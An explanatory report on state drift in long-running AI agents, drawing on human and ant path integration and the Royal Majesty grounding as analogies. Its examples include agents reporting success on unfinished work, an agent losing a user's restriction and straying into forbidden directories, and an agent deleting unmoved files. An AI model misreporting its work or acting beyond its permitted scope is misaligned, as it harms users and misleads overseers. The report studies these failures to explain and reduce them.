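# Drift in tracked world state as a reliability risk for long-horizon agents

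## What an agent tracks and how its record departs from the world

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment system. The model can't observe its surroundings directly, so it works from a record of things like which files exist, which orders have gone out and which instructions still apply. Over a long task this record can become inaccurate, a problem researchers call state drift. If nothing corrects the record, the agent keeps choosing actions that would make sense if the record were accurate but may do damage. State drift matters most in long tasks that nobody watches step by step, because one wrong entry can affect many later steps.

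In this invented example, an agent has to reorganise a project's shared folders. The job involves 300 files, ten new folders and about 200 steps. The user gives one restriction at the start: to leave the `contracts` folder where it is, because a law firm has links to its files.

### The loop and the record

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives a working definition of agents as language models using tools in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the software around the model, builds a prompt from the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's message. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the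 model answers without requesting a tool. In one round of the folder task, the model might list `old/photos`, note that it holds 40 photographs and request a command that moves them.

The agent observes, updates its record and acts, but no step in this loop compares the record with the disk. The agent sees the disk only when it makes a tool call that reads from it, and then only the part it requested.

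The record can be stored in several places. One is the context, the text the model receives on each call. Many agents also keep notes, such as a to-do list in a file, and some have a memory store that outlasts the session and returns old entries on request. The record can also be in the activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes the text. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, recovered a coarse map from the activations of a model navigating a grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. These copies can disagree. The notes may still list the photographs as pending when the context already shows the move, and the next action depends on which copy the model uses.

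The true state is how the environment is at a given step, including the files and the user's wishes. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) likewise includes database contents and user preferences. The tracked state is the agent's own estimate of the true state, wherever the agent holds it. A state error is any difference between the two that matters to the task, such as a wrong location for an invoice. A forgotten file size usually does not count. A fix, in the navigator's sense, is an observation of the true state, independent of the agent's record, that the agent uses to correct that record. Drift is state error that persists or grows over steps because nothing corrects it.

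Singh (2026), in *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents*, writes the update as

$$\hat{s}_t = f(\hat{s}_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}),$$

where $\hat{s}_t$ is the tracked state at step $t$, $o_t$ the latest observation and $a_{t-1}$ the last action. The first argument is where the trouble comes in. Each version of the record grows out of the version before it, so an error passes into the next version unless the new observation happens to bear on it.

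### Four ways the record goes wrong

At step 12 the agent lists `old/reports`, which holds 130 files. The tool prints the first 100 and adds a line about the rest, but the agent records 100 reports. This is a misread result, in which the agent updates its record incorrectly from a correct observation.

At step 47 the agent issues a single command to move all 40 photographs. The harness stops the command at its time limit, after 25 have been moved, and returns an empty output, just as it would after a successful move. The agent then writes "photos moved", which is an assumed success. *AgentProg* (2025) describes a similar case in which a phone has returned to its home screen, but the agent operating it assumes it is still editing and tries to press a Save button that is no longer there. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors to the usual design, in which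 the agent that performs a subtask also judges whether it is complete. A wrong judgement can then enter the record and become a premise for later decisions.

Around step 90, a colleague saves five new documents into `drafts`, a folder that the agent has already emptied and ticked off. The agent gets no message about this, and no later command fails because of it. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a missed change lasts because a value the agent has read stays in its context as a fixed premise, even after someone else changes what it describes. In the paper's example, two agents work on one cluster of servers. One looks for services that run a faulty software version and repairs them. The other sets up a trial copy of one of these services, using the version it read before the repair. The first agent drew up its list before the copy existed, so it doesn't repair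 the copy. Neither agent reasons badly, but both report success while the copy still runs the faulty version.

At step 130 the conversation nears the model's context limit, and the harness performs a compaction, replacing the long history with a shorter summary. The summary includes the new folder layout and the progress so far but omits the restriction on `contracts`, which nobody had mentioned since step 1. Anthropic warns about this loss of context "whose importance only becomes apparent later". *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem more generally. The harness has to settle on the summary before the next query arrives, so it cannot fit the summary to what the agent will need. Each later compaction works from the earlier summary, so it cannot recover a rule that the earlier summary left out.

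The full log is often still stored, but the model no longer receives it. Rereading it at every turn would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that using Claude Fable 5 to condense a long coding session from 800,000 tokens (word fragments) into one fresh summary of 100,000 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

By step 180 the agent's record is wrong in four places, but its actions still look reasonable. It decides to remove `old/photos`, which its notes describe as empty. The agent has permission to do this, and the command will run. If it uses `rmdir`, which fails when a folder contains anything, the error message would let it correct its notes. If it uses `rm -r`, it will delete the folder along with the 15 photographs that were never moved.

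The example also shows that an error can persist without growing. Singh measures the mismatch at each step with a function $D(s_t, \hat{s}_t)$, for instance the number of wrong facts, and adds the values up over the whole task:

$$\Delta_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} D(s_t, \hat{s}_t).$$

The single false entry about the photographs is wrong from step 47 to step 200. If the agent never discovers the error, it adds 154 to this total, even though the record is no more wrong at step 200 than at step 47. A rising total is therefore not evidence that errors are causing further errors. Checking for that requires looking at $D$ at each step.

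### Belief states

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) models acting under uncertainty about the state of the world as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent never receives the state itself, only observations that depend on it. A POMDP consists of sets of possible world states, actions and observations, and a reward for each action in each state. A function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability that the agent then observes $o$.

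What it can have is a belief state, a probability for every state the world might be in. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, write it for language-model agents as $b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$, the probability that the current state is $s$, given the history $h_t$ of the interaction. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the rule of Kaelbling and colleagues for the new belief is

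$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front of it weights that probability by how likely the agent's observation would be in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

In the photograph example, suppose that a bulk move finishes 95 times in 100 (all the numbers here are invented). Right after the command, the agent's belief that all the photographs have moved should be 0.95. The agent then lists the old folder and sees files. The probability of seeing them is 0.01 if the move finished (because of a stale listing, say) and 0.99 if it did not. Weighting these by the agent's prior beliefs gives 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 and 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495, so its belief that the move finished falls to 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 0.16.

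If the agent rereads its own note instead, its belief stays at 0.95. It wrote "photos moved" because the output was empty, and it would have written the same words whether or not the move had finished. The observation is equally probable in both cases, so it cancels out of the formula. A fix has to be independent of the record because rereading the notes, however often, gives the agent no new information about the disk.

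The note also leaves out the agent's uncertainty. Kaelbling and colleagues consider letting an agent keep only the most probable state of the world, but they reject this as insufficient in general, because a lost agent may need to ask for directions or look for a landmark, and to do so it must take its own uncertainty into account. "Photos moved" gives the move a probability of one and leaves zero for the possibility that it failed. In the formula, a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the agent sees. A language model does not follow the formula and may well correct the note when a listing contradicts it, but the note gives it no reason to ask for the listing.

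No agent could keep the complete belief state, since 300 files in ten folders give $10^{300}$ possible arrangements from file locations alone. One alternative is the plain conversation history, which *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* treats as the agent's state on the ground that the model's choices already depend on it. Luo and colleagues, whose own agents write out an explicit belief, object that a history mixes evidence about past states with guesses made along the way, and that having access to all this is not the same as having an estimate of the present state. The objection seems right. An unabridged history contains everything a correct belief could rest on, but the model still has to work out the present state correctly from it each time it acts.

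### Neighbouring failures

Drift in the tracked state is easy to confuse with goal drift, which Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. If the agent keeps searching for duplicate photographs and never gets to the invoices, its goal has changed, though its record of the folders may be accurate throughout. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this pattern, in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal even though the individual actions may still be reasonable.

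It is harder to tell why an agent has broken the restriction on the `contracts` folder. Arike and colleagues give an example of goal drift in which a coding agent at first keeps to certain directories and gradually spreads into forbidden ones. An agent that had lost the restriction in a compaction would behave the same way. Their method examines behaviour rather than internal states, so it does not distinguish an agent that has lost a rule from one that has stopped caring about it. Having the user repeat the restriction might help distinguish them. If the agent immediately respects it again, a gap in the record is the more likely explanation, though a reminder can also strengthen a weakened aim.

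An agent can retrieve a record that was accurate when written and still act wrongly because the world has since changed. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, give the example of an assistant that repays a friend through a phone number and saves the payment details. The number later passes to another person. When asked to pay the friend again, the assistant finds its note and sends the money to a stranger. This is not a retrieval failure, in which the correct fact is in the store and the agent does not find it, so better search would not have helped.

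In a reasoning error, the agent draws a wrong conclusion from correct facts. For example, it correctly records that 25 of 40 photographs have moved but calculates that ten remain. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that an agent may represent its situation correctly but fail to act on that representation. These failures can turn into state errors. If the agent writes "ten left" in its notes, the arithmetic mistake becomes a false entry that stays in its record.

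Many mistakes never get that far. For example, when the agent mistypes a path, the system returns an error saying that no such file exists, and the agent tries again. The loop corrects this state error after one step.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "state drift" only for cases where the relevant fact is already in the context and the agent acts on a stale or incomplete version of it. This report uses the term more broadly, so it also covers the colleague's five documents, which never entered the context.

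### How far the comparison with navigation goes

A navigator with no landmarks in view estimates the ship's position from its speed, its heading and the time elapsed. This is called dead reckoning. Animals and people on foot do something similar when they add up their own movements, which biologists call path integration. The agent with the folders likewise works out where things are largely from its own actions. Each estimate builds on the one before, and the agent can find an error only by checking something outside its record. Navigation also has a long practical literature on how such errors build up and how often a navigator needs to check the ship's position independently.

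Comparing an agent's record to a ship's estimate of its position can mislead, because position is continuous. An estimate that is half a mile off is usually better than one that is five miles off, but a record that a file is in a folder is either right or wrong. Kaelbling and colleagues make a related point about a robot in an office building. Engineers often describe a robot's uncertainty as an ellipse around its most likely position, but this robot may be nearly sure that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. Averaging the two would put it on a floor where it almost certainly is not.

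Errors also spread differently. In dead reckoning, every error in speed or heading feeds into a single running estimate of position. The agent's mistake about the photographs doesn't affect what it knows about the invoices, and it does harm only through steps that depend on it, such as removing the old folder. A count that the agent updates over many steps is closer to dead reckoning.

The other difference favours the agent, which can list a folder at any time, whereas a ship in fog may be unable to take a fix. Drift in the folder task therefore comes less from a lack of evidence than from the lack of any prompt to look. But every check takes time and adds text to the context, and an agent that verified all 300 files before each of its 200 steps would make 60,000 checks. Ren and Zhang treat this as an economic choice between trusting a stored answer, verifying it and solving the task again.

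The agent also can't look everything up. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that an agent can reread its own files after a compaction, but a rule that existed only in the conversation is lost if the summary leaves it out. At step 179, the agent can still find the 15 photographs by listing the folder, but it can't learn that way that it was supposed to leave `contracts` alone. It would have to ask the user or search the old log, and it has no record that there was a rule to look for.

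## People walking without landmarks and the errors that grow with distance

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* forages alone on the salt pans of Tunisia for small animals that have died in the heat. Its trips can cover more than a kilometre and last over an hour (Bollig, Freire et al., 2026, *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*). Once it has found food, it runs almost straight back to the nest instead of retracing its winding route. It navigates by path integration, taking direction from the sky and distance from its own steps. The nest entrance is a small hole in flat ground, and the ant's estimate of its position contains some error by the time it arrives, so it often misses the hole and has to search.

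Path integration is convenient for studying drift because the tracked state is just a position. An experimenter can measure the true position at any moment and compare it with the tracked one.

### An experiment with 56 walkers

*Sources of path integration error in young and aging humans* (Stangl, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2020) tested 30 adults aged 19 to 26 and 26 adults aged 62 to 78. Participants wore earmuffs and a virtual-reality headset that showed a textured ground and landmarks drawn as if they were infinitely far away. Like the ant, participants could use these landmarks as a compass but had to work out their position from their own movement.

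An experimenter led each participant by a wooden stick along 48 unmarked curved paths with an average length of 17.7 metres. The paths were curved so that the experiment would measure a running estimate. On a route made of straight legs and corners, people can memorise the shape and work out the way back afterwards. Participants stopped at four points along each path, except on 18 paths where they stopped only at the end. When they stopped, they gave the straight-line distance to the start in metres and centimetres and turned to face the start.

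The error at each stop was the distance between the true starting point and where the participant's answer placed it. For most people, the error grew from stop to stop, and the older group made larger errors on average at all four stops. Still, participants were not simply guessing, since the correlation between estimated and true coordinates ranged from 0.64 to 0.94 across the stops.

### Five ways to go wrong

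Stangl and colleagues described the walker's estimate with a stochastic differential equation, which gives the change in a quantity from moment to moment and includes a random part:

$$\frac{d\hat{x}}{dt} = -\beta\hat{x} + \alpha v + b + \sigma_0\,\xi(t).$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the estimated position relative to the start and $v$ is the true walking velocity. For a perfect walker, $\alpha$ is one and the other parameters are zero, so the estimate changes exactly as the position does.

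The velocity gain $\alpha$ multiplies the walker's movement, so someone with a gain of 0.9 registers nine metres for every ten walked. The leak $\beta$ shrinks the estimate towards the starting point by a fixed fraction per unit of time, so older movement counts for less than recent movement. The additive bias $b$ pulls the estimate in one constant direction, however the walker moves. The last term adds random disturbances $\xi(t)$ with no preferred direction, and $\sigma_0$ sets their size. This noise accumulates because each disturbance stays in the estimate unless there is a leak.

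The fifth source of error, reporting noise, arises when the participant turns the estimate into an answer. If $d$ and $\varphi$ are the distance and direction in the participant's head, the reported values are

$$\hat{d} = d\,e^{\sigma_d\eta_d}, \qquad \hat{\varphi} = \varphi + \sigma_\varphi\eta_\varphi,$$

where $\eta_d$ and $\eta_\varphi$ are random numbers. The exponential makes the error in reported distance proportional to the distance itself, so someone eight metres from the start typically misses by twice as much as someone four metres away. A slip in reporting has no effect on the next stop, whereas accumulating noise carries over, and this difference lets the model separate the two.

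Stangl and colleagues fitted a seven-parameter model to each participant's answers. To measure how much each source of error mattered, they set its parameter to the ideal value, left the others unchanged and calculated how far the predicted squared error fell. Removing the accumulating noise reduced the squared error by 50 to 55%, and correcting the gain reduced it by 25 to 26%. Noise in reporting distance accounted for 14 to 15% and noise in reporting direction for 12 to 13%, while the leak and the additive bias contributed under 3% each. These shares need not add up to 100% because the sources interact.

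The older adults had more accumulating noise, more leak and more additive bias than the younger ones, but only the noise contributed significantly more to their error.

### Standing still costs almost nothing

The noise could be in the input, if the brain misjudges each movement as it happens. It could also be in the integrator, the part of the brain that keeps the running total, if the stored estimate is unstable. An unstable estimate would keep getting worse while the person stood still.

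Walks with and without intermediate stops ended with very similar errors. They covered about the same distance, but walks with stops took 88.7 seconds on average and those without took 35.2, so the slower walks should have ended with clearly larger errors if error built up with time. Stangl and colleagues also found little sign that people who walked faster, and so finished sooner, were more accurate. A version of their model in which noise builds up with time did worse than the distance version by 194 points for young participants and 525 for older ones, on a scale where a gap well above ten counts as very strong evidence. They concluded that most of the noise comes from the senses' estimate of movement, though they allowed for a smaller contribution from inside the integrator.

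The test is strongest as evidence against noise that builds up while the brain is only holding an estimate. Errors would also grow with distance if the brain stored positions perfectly but made a small random mistake each time it added a movement to the total, and the stops could not reveal those mistakes. In either case, the errors arise during updates. For an agent, this would make the number of updates a better guide to the expected error than the hours elapsed. The comparison is limited because the start of a walk stays fixed, while an agent's surroundings can change as it waits, as the `drafts` folder did.

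### Leak, speed bias and a disagreement about causes

Earlier researchers had blamed errors with a consistent direction. Lappe and colleagues had explained people's mistakes about distance by a leak, and Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues by a bias in judging speed. *Perceived travel distance depends on the speed and direction of self-motion* (2024) sets out the leaky model for travel along a line. In the notation used above, but with the leak measured per metre, someone who has travelled a distance $d$ estimates it as

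$$p(d) = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\left(1 - e^{-\beta d}\right).$$

If the gain were perfect and the leak were an invented 2% per metre, a ten-metre trip would feel like 9.1 metres and a fifty-metre trip like 31.6, so the shortfall would grow from 9% to 37%. The model also explains an apparently opposite mistake. People who travel first and then indicate how far they went tend to give too short a distance, but people who see a target and then travel to where it was tend to stop too early, as if they had gone further than they had. In the second task, people keep track of the distance still to go. The leak shrinks that number too, so it reaches zero before they reach the target.

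Stangl and colleagues give two reasons for disagreeing with this work. The earlier models had only a few terms, so the estimated leak may have included errors from sources the models left out. The earlier participants also watched movement on a screen, without the signals from muscles, joints and the inner ear that walking provides. In rodents, poorer signals of this kind lead to underestimates of displacement, so the screen may have caused some of the measured bias.

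In a direct comparison, the full model outperformed the variant closest to Lappe's by more than 30,000 points in each age group. Most of that margin has little to do with leak or accumulating noise. For the young adults, removing only the reporting noise worsened the full model's score by 27,103 points, while replacing accumulating noise with constant noise worsened it by 2,035. Accumulating noise is the largest part of the error, but the evidence for it is the 2,035-point difference, which is still very large by the usual standard.

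One step in the method may also make bias look smaller than it is. People differ in how they convert a felt distance into metres, so Stangl and colleagues had each participant walk straight lines of 2, 6 and 10 metres and report the lengths, then used those answers to rescale the participant's other reports. But a participant who registers only nine metres of a ten-metre walk will also report nine on the test line, so the rescaling removes a real path integration error along with any error in converting to metres. The 25 to 26% figure for gain was calculated after this rescaling.

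*Path integration in large-scale space and with novel geometries* (Harootonian, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) did find a consistent shortfall when people had to walk back to their starting point rather than give an answer in metres. Participants walked without vision on a treadmill that allows movement in any direction. Vibrations in handheld controllers guided them along two sides of a triangle, and they then had to return to the start on their own. When the way back was ten metres, they walked 8.7 metres on average and turned about 35 degrees too far. In a second experiment, with distances up to around 100 metres, the shortfall grew with distance. Treadmill walking differs from ordinary walking, and these participants lacked the compass that Stangl's had. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that noise is the dominant source of error in path integration generally. That may be true mainly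 for short walks with good movement signals and a reliable heading.

### How bias and noise grow

The length of the walk matters because bias and noise accumulate at different rates. Suppose that step $i$ adds an error $b + e_i$ to a running total. The bias $b$ is the same at every step, and $e_i$ is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. After $n$ steps the total error is

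$$E_n = bn + (e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n).$$

Squaring this gives $(bn)^2$, a cross term between the bias and the random sum, and the square of the random sum. The cross term averages zero because the random errors do. If the errors at different steps are independent, each product $e_i e_j$ with $i \neq j$ also averages zero, which leaves $n$ squares with an average of $s^2$ each. The mean squared error is therefore

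$$\overline{E_n^2} = (bn)^2 + s^2n.$$

The square roots of the two terms are $bn$ for bias and $s\sqrt{n}$ for noise. The bias part grows faster with $n$ because biased errors add up, while random errors partly cancel one another. The table uses a bias of 0.01 units per step and noise of 0.1.

| Steps | Bias part | Noise part | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
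| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 100.5 |

Bias and noise contribute equally to the error when $n = (s/b)^2$, which here is 100 steps. With fewer steps, the error is mostly noise, and someone looking at it might reasonably ignore the bias. By 10,000 steps, almost all of the error comes from the bias.

Short tests are also poor at detecting the bias. The average error per step over $n$ steps has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, which falls to the size of the bias only at the same 100 steps. A tester would need about 400 steps to see the bias at two standard errors. An agent that tracks a stock count or an account balance could pass many 50-step trials with small, apparently random errors and still be far from the true value after several thousand steps.

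By the same arithmetic, doubling the length of a walker's straight path would quadruple the squared error from a wrong gain but only double the squared error from noise. The ratio of the first to the second, about one to two in Stangl's results, would become roughly even. Curved paths weaken this effect because the error from a wrong gain is a fixed fraction of the distance from the start, so it shrinks when the path turns back, while accumulated noise does not.

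For turning on the spot, Harootonian, Ekstrom and Wilson (2022), in *Combination and competition between path integration and landmark navigation*, built a model with the same structure. Both the average error and the variance rise linearly with the angle turned, so the typical random error rises with the square root of the angle. Real data don't always follow these simple laws. *Path integration in Alzheimer's disease*, a review, reports that errors in the distance walked home grow only logarithmically with the length of the outward path. In Stangl's equation, a leak makes the variance of the noise level off at $\sigma_0^2/2\beta$, since old errors fade along with the rest of the estimate. But true information about the position fades too, so the estimate falls further and further short. Recurrent neural networks, which carry a state from one step to the next, can also show error that grows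 linearly.

### Landmarks and walls

These errors would matter little if the walker could see the surroundings now and then. Harootonian, Ekstrom and Wilson tested how people use such a glimpse. Thirty students stood in a virtual room, turned away from its door and then tried to turn back to it in the dark. On most trials, they saw the room for 0.3 seconds partway through the turn. The view was roughly right in 70% of these trials and showed a random direction in the rest. The experimenters did not warn the students that the view could mislead them.

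Some students largely ignored the glimpse, and others relied on it almost completely. According to the best-fitting model, however, nearly all followed the same strategy. When the glimpse differed only a little from their own estimate, they combined the two, much as a Kalman filter weights a prediction and a measurement by their reliability. When the two were far apart, they used one or the other. This is sensible, since the average of a good estimate and a badly misleading one is still wrong. But a walker who has drifted a long way may therefore reject the observation that would have corrected the estimate.

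Recordings from mice show a correction in more detail. Grid cells are neurons that fire when the animal is at any of many places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Many researchers think they support path integration. *Environmental Boundaries as an Error Correction Mechanism for Grid Cells* (Hardcastle, Ganguli and Giocomo, 2015) analysed 91 of these cells in mice exploring a box one metre square. Each time a cell fired, it measured how far the mouse was from the centre of that cell's nearest usual firing place. When mice spent more than a minute away from the walls, this distance averaged 1.12 times the radius of a firing place in the 20 seconds after they left a wall, and 1.29 times in the 20 seconds before they next reached one.

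The error grew by only about 0.01 centimetres per second, but Hardcastle and colleagues estimate that without correction it would ruin the pattern within tens of minutes. The firing places shifted rather than blurred, and over spans of about ten seconds they tended to keep shifting the same way. A pattern that has drifted like this is as orderly as an accurate one, so its order is not evidence that it is right. The growth law also assumes that errors are independent. When successive errors share a direction, their total grows faster than the square root until the direction changes.

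Visiting a wall reduced the error, even if the mouse didn't touch it. Pausing in the open part of the box didn't reduce it. A wall on the north side shows the mouse how far north it is but not how far east, and the cells became more accurate only along the north–south line. Likewise, an agent that lists one folder corrects only its record of that folder.

A correction can't be more reliable than the landmark it is based on. *Environmental deformations dynamically shift the grid cell spatial metric* examines what happens when experimenters move the walls of a familiar box. If walls reset the grid pattern, the pattern should shift according to which wall the animal last encountered, so the animal's map would depend on its recent route.

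Landmarks can also correct the cause of a bias. *Continuous Bump Attractor Networks Require Explicit Error Coding for Gain Recalibration* describes an experiment in which virtual landmarks moved as a rat or mouse moved, so its path integration always disagreed with what it saw. After long exposure, the animal's brain changed its path-integration gain to reduce the mismatch, and the new gain remained when the experimenters switched the landmarks off. Resetting a position removes the accumulated error but leaves the bias $b$, so error builds up again. Correcting the gain lowers $b$ itself. In this experiment, though, the gain that the brain learned from the moving landmarks was wrong for the real floor.

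### Searching more widely after a longer trip

When an ant reaches the place where it expects its nest and finds nothing, it walks in increasingly large loops, returning to that place between them. Merkle, Knaden and Wehner (2006), in *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants*, asked whether ants search more widely when their estimate of the nest's position is likely to be less accurate. They trained ants to visit food 5, 10 or 20 metres from the nest, caught them at the food and released them about 100 metres away, on flat ground without obvious landmarks. Each ant ran the route that would have led home from the food, then searched for the nest.

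The centre of the ants' search lay a median of 2.00 metres from the correct spot for ants tested over 5 metres, 3.04 metres for those tested over 10 and 4.30 metres for those tested over 20. This is close to a square-root law, in which the error doubles when the distance quadruples. But three distances are too few to establish a law, and the errors at the points where the ants ended their straight run grew less regularly, from 1.27 to 2.45 to 2.47 metres.

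The ants also searched a larger area after longer trips, as if they trusted their estimate less. In the folder example, the note "photos moved" doesn't lead an agent to make this adjustment. Differences between ant species may reflect the same kind of adjustment. *Accuracy and spread of nest search behaviour in the Saharan silver ant* reports that search variance is about 2.8 times larger in a species that lives on dunes, where slopes and slipping sand probably make steps a poorer measure of distance.

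Meeting ants from a foreign colony can also widen the search. Bollig and colleagues let ants run home from food ten metres away and stopped them at the expected nest site, where some met four foreign ants. These ants then searched more widely than ants that had met nobody, as expected if foreigners indicate the wrong place. Meeting nestmates did not narrow the search. The ants that had met foreigners also walked faster throughout the 15-minute recording, so agitation may explain part of their wider search.

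An ant doesn't need to know its actual error to adapt its search, and Merkle and colleagues say that it surely can't measure its uncertainty. To find out what it uses instead, Merkle and Wehner (2010), in *Desert ants use foraging distance to adapt the nest search*, compared ants that had visited food at the same distance from the nest but had walked routes of different lengths. The width of the search depended on the straight-line distance from the nest, which path integration already gives the ant, and not on the number of steps. But if errors build up with every metre walked, as they did in Stangl's participants, an ant that has wandered for a long time close to home will search too narrowly. Software could avoid this mistake by counting the updates an agent has made since its last fix.

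## The grounding of the Royal Majesty after 34 hours of dead reckoning

Navigators using dead reckoning allow a wider margin of error as time passes, because they know their position estimate is getting worse. In June 1995 the officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* allowed no such margin, because they thought their positions came from satellites. The ship was in fact on dead reckoning for almost the whole trip from Bermuda to the Massachusetts coast, and it ran aground about 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres) from where they believed it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), reconstructs the voyage from the ship's logs and the officers' testimony.

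### From Bermuda to the shoal

The ship left St. George's at noon on 9 June, bound for Boston with 1,509 people on board. It got its position from a GPS receiver whose antenna was on the roof of the bridge. The antenna cable lay exposed on the roof, where crew members sometimes walked, and someone had painted over it at least twice. At 12:52 the connection began to fail. The signal returned briefly at 13:09 and disappeared for good less than three minutes later.

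The ship's owner had set up the receiver to switch to dead reckoning whenever satellite data stopped. The receiver now calculated the position from the ship's compass heading and speed and sent the result to the autopilot, which steered by it as before. The calculation did not account for the wind and current, which were pushing the ship west.

The planned route ran north through shipping lanes marked by buoys, well east of the shoals around Nantucket. At about 18:45 on 10 June, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the first buoy, BA. The ship passed the target at 19:20, but glare from the setting sun prevented him from identifying it by eye. The target was probably the AR buoy, which marks a wreck about 15 miles from BA. When the master telephoned to ask about BA, the chief officer said that they had passed it and that he had detected it on radar.

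The second officer took over at 20:00. About half an hour later, a lookout reported a yellow light, and then both lookouts reported several high red lights. The red lights were on Nantucket radio towers, which ships in the lanes can't normally see. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy, BB, but told the master that he had. Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead.

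At 22:20 the ship veered. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered a hard right turn, but the ship grounded on Rose and Crown Shoal at 22:25, before the helmsman could respond. Nobody was hurt. Five tugs freed the ship the next day, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB writes that the crew failed to notice the problem for more than 34 hours, which matches the time since departure, but the satellite data had been missing for about 33 hours according to the ship's log.

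### A drift of half a knot

The drift was small and ordinary. The NTSB estimates that the east-northeast wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, enough to carry the ship about eight miles in 24 hours. The wind also pushed directly on the ship's tall sides. An error of 17 miles over 33 hours is an average drift of about half a knot, and the ship averaged nearly 19 knots, so its actual path differed from the planned one by less than two degrees. Because the wind kept pushing the same way, the drift acted as a bias, and the error grew roughly in proportion to time.

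The master checked the ship's progress several times during the evening. A map of the route on the radar screen showed the ship within 200 metres of its planned track. But the autopilot was steering to keep the *reported* position on the track, so the close match was no evidence of the ship's true position.

### The warnings that the receiver had lost its satellites

The receiver signaled the mode switch with a one-second chirp, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm, but the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. It also displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant it had no satellite solution. These letters stayed on the screen for the rest of the voyage, in much smaller characters than the position. The receiver could also trigger an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

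The officers knew what the letters meant and copied coordinates from this screen every hour, yet all of them testified that they had not noticed the letters. The letters had often appeared during signal interruptions, which usually lasted a few minutes, and the NTSB suggests that the officers had learned to pay them little attention.

The autopilot failed to detect the change for a different reason. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had programmed it to mark its data as invalid during dead reckoning but to go on identifying itself as a GPS device. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS device without a satellite signal to send blank positions, stop transmitting or repeat the same position. The company had not programmed the autopilot to check the marker for invalid data. The industry's standard list of receiver modes had no entry for dead reckoning, so the two companies had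 handled it in incompatible ways.

A further safeguard compared the receiver's position with one the autopilot calculated itself, and sounded a loud alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. But the autopilot's calculation was also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed readings, so both positions had the same error and agreed. Each time they agreed, the autopilot also restarted its calculation from the receiver's position. This check was good at catching sudden jumps, which had set off the alarm on earlier voyages, but it could miss an error that grew a little at a time.

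### Evidence that the officers missed or explained away

The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which finds its position from radio stations on land. It showed the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. If the drift was steady, the GPS and Loran-C positions would have differed by several miles by the first night. The second officer testified that he used Loran-C only as a backup if GPS failed. The chief officer said he compared the two positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. His account is hard to reconcile with a working Loran-C receiver, because the ship was probably more than ten miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

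The master required hourly plots on a paper chart, but the officers took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. The plots therefore agreed with the radar map but provided no independent check on it. Similarly, an agent can't verify what is on disk by rereading its own notes.

The depth sounder could have provided an independent check. Its alarm was normally set to sound at less than three metres of water under the keel, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for use in port. The NTSB estimates that, at the usual setting, the alarm might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

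The buoys are a harder case because the chief officer did look for BA and found a radar target at the expected time and place. That was reasonable evidence, but radar could not distinguish one buoy from another. He could have told them apart by their lights, since BA flashes four times every 20 seconds and AR once every 2.5 seconds. He said he saw no need to confirm the target's identity because it matched the GPS and radar displays, but the position on those displays was what he needed to check.

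When the BB buoy did not appear, the second officer told the master he had seen it. He explained afterwards that the GPS had shown the ship on track and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". That might have explained one missing buoy, but the red lights made it much less plausible. His false report kept the master from investigating.

The NTSB criticises the officers for "sailing the map display", but its finding of probable cause also includes their training and the design of the equipment. *On Your Watch*, a human-factors study of the accident, puts more emphasis on the equipment and attributes the accident to "automation surprises". The two explanations are compatible, since the equipment hid the change of mode but the second officer still had enough evidence that evening to discover the error.

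### How errors grow in an inertial system

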